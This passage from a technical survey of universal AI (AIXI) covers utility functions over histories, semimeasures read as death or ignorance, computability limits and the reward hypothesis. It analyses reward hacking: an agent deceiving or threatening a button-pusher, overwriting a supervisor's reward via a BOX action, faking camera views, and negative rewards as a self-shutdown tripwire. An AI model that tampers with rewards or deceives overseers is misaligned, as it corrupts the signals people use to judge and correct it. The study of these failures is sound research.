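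Orseau and Ring's 2012 model has no executor, because the environment itself computes the agent. In its most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's memory tape. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that this version seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer agents that use reflective oracles, which allow AIQI's hypotheses to cover AIQI itself. Those agents still have unlimited computing power, and it is an open question how they would treat improvements to their own programs.

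Wyeth and Hutter also tried a more direct approach with an agent called joint AIXI. AIXI assumes that it will choose its own future actions, which is false if something rewrites its program. Joint AIXI instead uses the universal prior to predict actions and observations together, as a single sequence. They prove that this can fail even in a world where each observation copies the latest action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes lastingly confident of the copying rule, although joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence itself. The failure is related to the universal prior's probabilities adding up to less than one. If the agent rescales its forecasts to add up to one, it learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes.

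## Universal agents with arbitrary utility functions

Ring, Orseau and Hibbard each designed agents around a few chosen objectives. Giving AIXI an arbitrary utility function is a more general problem. The formula is easy to change, but it is harder to ensure that an optimal policy exists over an infinite future and to decide what utility to assign to a history that ends early.

### Two proposals from 2012

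Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, starts from an AIXI that gets a reward whenever a person called Bob pushes a button. Instead of helping Bob, it could threaten Bob, deceive Bob or get somebody else to push the button. Heinisch therefore replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a single number $U(h_m)$, which depends on all the actions and observations up to the final step:

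$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m} U(h_m)\,\xi(h_m).$$

AIXI is the special case in which $U$ adds up the rewards. Heinisch calls the general problem strictly harder, because designers have to know the utility function in advance, whereas Bob can judge each result as it comes.

With a final step and finitely many possible observations, there are finitely many histories to average over, so expected utility is always finite. With infinitely many possible observations, it may not be. If observation $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and utility $2^n$, each observation adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Heinisch cites de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) for a proof of this kind of divergence. That paper also applies utility to complete sequences of perceptions.

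A few weeks later, Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that Heinisch's utility function still takes in only what the agent can see and do. It could penalize actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties. In AIXI's worlds, the program $q$ and the agent's actions determine everything that happens, so Mennen made these the inputs to the utility function:

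$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h_m} U(q, a_1\dots a_m)\,2^{-|q|}.$$

Mennen concludes that this agent wouldn't wirehead, but that depends on $U$. If $U$ runs the program and counts the rewards it outputs, the agent is AIXI. To do better, $U$ has to find the tea or the patient in every program that might be the world. Hibbard's designers face the same matching problem, but they have a single chosen model to work with.

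The two formulas are also closer than they look. For any $U$ of Mennen's kind, we can define a utility over histories by averaging over the programs that survive:

$$u(h_m) = \frac{1}{\xi(h_m)}\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h_m} U(q, a_1\dots a_m)\,2^{-|q|}.$$

Putting this $u$ into Heinisch's formula cancels the factor $\xi(h_m)$ and gives Mennen's formula exactly. The robot whose utility is the probability that there is tea in the cup therefore fits either formula. Its utility function depends on the prior, as the knowledge seekers' utility functions do. (Neither Heinisch nor Mennen points out this equivalence.)

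### When waiting is always better

Mennen also considered an agent that lives forever, and found a utility function for which it does badly. The agent has two actions, WAIT and ACT. If it first chooses ACT at step $n$, its utility is $1 - 1/n$. If it waits forever, its utility is 0. Acting at step 10 is worth 0.9, acting at step 100 is worth 0.99, and no plan is worth 1. At every step, the agent can do better by waiting longer before it acts, so it never acts and gets a utility of 0.

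Wyeth and Hutter use nearly the same example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where the environment gives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ when the agent first acts, at step $t$. Any policy that acts can be improved by acting one step later, so there is no best policy, and the agent has made no error in its calculations. The knowledge seeker with an unlimited horizon has the same problem with the envelope that gains a digit at every step.

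To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. Let $\omega$ be an endless history and $\omega_{1:n}$ its first $n$ steps. As $n$ grows, the best and worst histories that begin with $\omega_{1:n}$ must both approach the utility of $\omega$ itself:

$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{\omega' \text{ begins with } \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{\omega' \text{ begins with } \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega').$$

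In other words, a long enough stretch of history determines the utility almost completely. The waiting example doesn't meet this condition, because after a million steps of waiting, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

If the utility function is continuous, a best policy exists because the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step. There is an infinite sequence of policies whose values approach the highest achievable value. Infinitely many of them share the same first action. Of those, infinitely many respond to the first observation in the same way, and so on. These shared choices define a limiting policy. By continuity, its value is the limit of the values in the sequence, so no policy does better. In the waiting example, the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and "act at step 1,000" approach "never act", whose value is 0.

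Discounting makes the payment continuous. If each step of delay multiplies the payment by 0.9, acting is worth 0.540 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5, so the agent acts at step 4. A discounted sum of bounded rewards and any utility that depends only on the first $m$ steps are also continuous.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. This utility function isn't continuous, yet pressing the button at once is optimal. For a utility function without a best policy, Mennen suggests choosing a small $\varepsilon$ at the start, picking any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest achievable value, and following it forever. An agent that commits to acting at step 1,000 loses only 0.001.

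### Histories that stop

Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all. AIXI has to keep them, so its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than one. A probability assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. The probability missing after history $h$ and action $a$ is

$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_o \nu(o \mid ha).$$

A simple semimeasure gives each string of $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n-1}$ instead of the usual $2^{-n}$. We can read this as a fair coin that has a 50% chance of never being tossed and is otherwise tossed forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure of this type corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over endless histories and histories that stop. The missing probability after a history is the chance that it stops there.

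This matters when choosing a utility function, because one that assigns values only to infinite histories is undefined for a history that stops after ten steps.

### Missing probability as death

If we take the missing probability literally, it is the probability that the world ends for the agent, which then gets no more observations and takes no more actions. Under this reading, the designers must give every finite history a utility.

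Wyeth and Hutter show what is at stake with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the world ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1.$$

An agent that always takes action 2 reaches step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so it gets

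$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac13\cdot 2 = \tfrac23.$$

The safe policy has the higher value, but this calculation implicitly gives every step after the end a reward of 0. On average, the risky policy misses steps with two thirds of the total weight. If each missed step had a reward of $d$ instead, the risky policy's value would be $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 d$, and the agent would prefer it for any $d$ above one half.

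Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent using AIXI's value recursion always behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though its formula contains no such state.

Adding the same number to every reward changes no decisions in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it can reverse them because the hidden zero stays fixed. If we subtract 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment, they become −2 and −1. The safe policy is now worth −2. The risky policy receives −1 only on the steps it reaches, for a total of −1/3, so the agent prefers to risk the end of its world.

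Martin and colleagues prove this for an informed agent that has an action leading to certain death. The agent avoids that action if its rewards are never negative and it can expect some positive reward by staying alive, but takes it if its rewards are all negative. Death is the worst outcome for an agent with rewards from 0 to 1 and the best for one with rewards from −1 to 0. The survival agent has a utility function that refers to its own code, whereas AIXI's drive to stay alive depends only on where its designers set zero in the reward range. Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became intelligent enough to be dangerous. This would work only if less capable versions of the agent could not find out how to shut themselves down.

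The Square knowledge seeker is open to the same reversal. Its utility, $-\rho(h)$, is never above 0. If its probabilities aren't rescaled to add up to one, an action certain to end the world before the step that counts scores 0, the highest possible score. Adding 1 to the utility doesn't change the agent's choices when the probabilities add up to one, but when they add up to less, it would make that action the worst instead of the best.

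AIXI also learns about its chance of dying, but only from the steps it survives. Compare a world that has a 10% chance of ending at each step with one that is otherwise identical but never ends. Each step the agent survives makes the dangerous world 0.9 times as likely relative to the safe one, so after 44 steps the ratio has fallen to under 1% of its original value. No observation can raise the ratio again, because the agent observes nothing once it is dead. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still expect other actions to kill it. For example, an agent that has always kept away from a cliff can go on believing that a jump would be fatal.

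Hutter originally defined the value of an endless life by taking the rewards up to step $m$, weighting them by the probability of the whole history up to $m$, and letting $m$ grow. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this formula counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01, followed by zeros forever. The formula values the first action at 0, so an agent using it chooses the second. Under the recursion used elsewhere in this report, the agent would choose the first action, because rewards received before the world ends still count.

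### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, even though the world continues. The missing probability then belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent does not know which one.

One can express this with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set, called the core of $\nu$, contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. Roughly, these are all the ways of handing out the missing probability among the possible continuations. A cautious agent can value a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set:

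$$\oint u\,d\nu \;=\; \min_{p \,\in\, \text{core}(\nu)} \int u\,dp.$$

The left side is a Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to non-additive probabilities.

If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The worst-case value then equals the value under the death reading, so the two interpretations lead to the same agent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this value also equals AIXI's usual recursive value.

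The lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so, as Wyeth and Hutter remark, the risky policy's worst-case value is higher than its recursive value. The worst-case value is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\cdot 1 = \tfrac43$, which exceeds the safe policy's value of 1, so the cautious agent chooses the risky policy. The table compares the treatments, with the older formula in the second row and an agent that rescales its probabilities to sum to one in the last.

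| Treatment of the missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2: safe policy | Rewards 1 and 2: risky policy | Rewards −2 and −1: safe policy | Rewards −2 and −1: risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with 0 for each missed step | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Only endless histories count | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.67 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

In the last two rows, subtracting 3 from the rewards lowers every value by 3 and doesn't change any decision. The worst case also falls by 3 because it is one of the possible rewards.

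This doesn't make the worst-case rule right. If the world in the example really ends, the agent that follows the rule has risked death because it believed that something must come next. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism about it, and they mention rescaling as an alternative that still needs a philosophical defence. The death reading is more flexible, since designers can assign any utility to a history that stops, including one higher than that of its worst continuation, which no worst-case rule can do.

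The agent's objective cannot be fully separated from its prior here. Two designers could assign the same value to every infinite history and use the same universal prior, yet build agents that differ in their willingness to risk death.

### What a machine could approximate

None of these agents can run on a real computer, but some are further from being computable than others, and Leike and Hutter measured how far. A function is *computable* if a program can output the answer and stop. It is *limit computable* if a program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. For example, no program can decide in general whether another program will halt. But we can run the other program, guess "no" while it runs and switch to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually correct, so the halting problem is limit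 computable.

If a problem isn't limit computable, a program can't solve it even by revising its guesses forever, unless it has an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise a real machine couldn't approximate it and it couldn't guide practical work.

They prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whatever universal computer defines its prior. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. A computable world could then predict them, as in Lattimore and Hutter's argument about computable policies, and give reward 0 until its first wrong prediction and 1 forever after. In this world AIXI would receive only zero rewards, and would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But AIXI's weight on this world would never fall below its initial value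 $w$, because the world predicts every observation correctly, so an unpredicted action would always have an expected value of at least $w$. AIXI would therefore eventually take an unpredicted action, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

The next table gives Leike and Hutter's upper limits. The results for knowledge seekers come from their paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

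| Agent | Best policy | Policy within a chosen tolerance of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Informed reward maximizer, in a computable world that never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with the recursive value | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI with the older value and an endless horizon | limit computable with a stronger oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |
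| Entropy seeker and information seeker, with a finite horizon | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |

The best policy is harder to compute than a nearly best one because of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, improving the estimates of their values will never prove that they are equal, so the agent may never get to apply its tie-breaking rule. An agent that tolerates a small loss can take whichever action looks better once the estimates are close enough. The tolerance can shrink to zero over time, at any computable rate.

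The older formula makes AIXI one level harder to compute because the agent has to work out which histories never end. For some universal computers, even its nearly optimal policies are not limit computable.

Changing the objective from reward to entropy or information doesn't raise these limits, and neither does rescaling the probabilities, as knowledge-seeking agents must. Removing every program that eventually halts would make computation much harder, because for some universal computers the resulting prior isn't limit computable.

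BayesExp combines a reward maximizer and an information seeker. Leike and Hutter expect that the original isn't limit computable, so they built a version that uses near-optimal policies. The policies can have an error of up to $2^{-t}$ when the agent pursues reward at step $t$, and up to half the current exploration threshold when it pursues information. This version is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

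Hibbard's agent is easier to compute than AIXI because it considers only programs with finite memory and uses only the best one. There is always a program that contains a copy of the whole history and therefore fits it perfectly. Any longer program must score worse because it cannot fit the history better, so the agent has finitely many programs to check. For a history of 1,000 bits there could be more than $2^{1000}$ of them, which makes the search infeasible in practice. The agent's advantage over AIXI comes from its narrower set of hypotheses, and a reward maximizer restricted in the same way would have the same advantage.

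Wyeth and Hutter extend the comparison to general utility functions. They prove that if a utility function is continuous, nonnegative and can be computably approximated from below, then the worst-case value of the best policy can also be computably approximated from below. This is a stronger property than limit computability because the estimates never overshoot.

We can see why if we run all the programs in parallel. At any moment, some will not yet have produced their next observation, and we can't tell whether they are slow or have stopped for good. The worst-case rule provisionally gives their weight the worst possible continuation, so if a slow program then produces an observation, the estimate can only rise. With negative rewards and the death reading, the estimate could also fall, because the agent would rather the program had stopped.

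The benefit is limited because updating on a history means dividing by its probability, which the agent can also only approximate from below, so its estimates can again rise or fall. Wyeth and Hutter note that their theorem doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's result about nearly optimal policies.

### Delivering a utility as reward

Putting a utility function into the agent might seem unnecessary, since something else could compute the utility and send it to the agent as a reward. A commenter on Heinisch's post argued that changing the equations couldn't affect wireheading anyway, because any real machine has to compute some number and choose the behaviour that makes it large, whether we call that number a reward or a utility.

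The general claim behind this objection is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and begin with the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

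1. The preferences compare any two lotteries.
2. They don't run in circles.
3. If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both cases.
4. If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms hold if and only if some utility function $u$ represents the preferences by its expected value. The axioms exclude some goals that people might want to give a machine, so agents with arbitrary utility functions don't cover every goal. Suppose a robot should do as many jobs as possible on average, with at most a 10% chance of breaking anything. Plan A does one job safely, and plan B does two jobs with a 20% chance of breakage, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays idle. Plan B then has a 10% chance of breakage, which is allowed, and does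 one job on average, while plan A does half a job. B is now better, which violates the third axiom.

Once there is a utility function, turning it into rewards is trivial. Pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

$$r_k = u(h_k) - u(h_{k-1}), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k = u(h_m) - u(h_0).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the most reward also has the most utility. For example, a robot that should make tea by step 10 gets a reward of 1 at the step when the tea is ready, and −1 if it later spills the tea.

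Bowling and colleagues point out that whoever computes this reward needs a complete memory of the history. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses rewards that depend only on the latest step. For that, a fifth axiom must hold, which amounts to requiring that the utility of a step $s$ followed by a history $h$ has the form

$$u(s\,h) = r(s) + \gamma(s)\,u(h),$$

with a discount $\gamma(s)$ between 0 and 1. Many simple goals don't fit. Suppose a robot has two steps and should add sugar to the tea in exactly one of them. Adding sugar at the second step is good if it did nothing at the first and bad otherwise, and no reward for the latest action alone can express this. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, likewise found tasks that no reward of this restricted kind can capture, along with efficient algorithms for telling which tasks they are.

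This limit doesn't apply to AIXI, because a program that generates its world can base each reward on the whole history. If every history continues and the reward always arrives as sent, the recoded agent ranks its policies exactly as the original does.

If a history can stop, recoding also determines the value of the stopped history. An agent whose world ends after five steps keeps the rewards it has received, so the history's value is its utility at step 5. Designers who wanted a different value would have to build the difference into the rewards given before the world ends.

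The larger problem is that the reward may be changed before it reaches the agent. Suppose the objective in the four-action room is a finished job. One agent computes the utility itself from its actions and its knowledge of the room. Another agent depends on a supervisor, who checks the job and sends the result as the pay signal, which BOX can overwrite.

| Who computes the value | WORK | BOX | Choice |
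|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its action and model | 1 | 0 | WORK |
| A supervisor who never makes a mistake | 1 | 1 | tie |
| A supervisor who overlooks one finished job in 100 | 0.99 | 1 | BOX |

Without BOX, all three agents would choose WORK. With BOX, their choices differ because the second and third agents' utility depends on the pay signal after the box could have changed it. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the supervisor issues $\check r$ and the agent maximizes $r = d_s(\check r)$. The theorem about the reward hypothesis concerns $\check r$, or equivalently assumes that $r = \check r$.

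The commenter is right that the name makes no difference. If the agent computes the changes in utility itself, from its own record of its actions and with its own model, it will still choose WORK even if we call those changes rewards. The commenter's separate, physical worry is that the agent could alter the part of its memory that holds the number. Everitt and colleagues' results imply that a realistic agent would judge that change with its present utility function and find that it doesn't finish the job.

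Computing the utility outside the agent also changes which variables the utility depends on. When the goal belongs to a designer, Bowling and colleagues define the designer's preferences over what the *designer* observes. If the supervisor watches the room through a camera, an agent can earn reward by manipulating what the camera shows, without tampering with the reward signal. An agent that computes the utility from its own model would gain nothing from this, provided its model represents the job correctly.

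In exchange, the supervisor can recognize a finished job without ever having to define one. Heinisch's agent needs the definition before it starts.

Recoding removes the property that distinguishes knowledge seekers. Suppose a device in the four-action room gives an agent a reward of 1 for every bit it learns about the switch. TEST earns the full reward once and nothing afterwards, while BOX can show a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent can fake the reward even though it can't fake the knowledge. The reward couldn't be exact for a universal knowledge seeker anyway, because the agent's utility depends on the incomputable prior $\xi$, so no device in a computable world could calculate that utility exactly.
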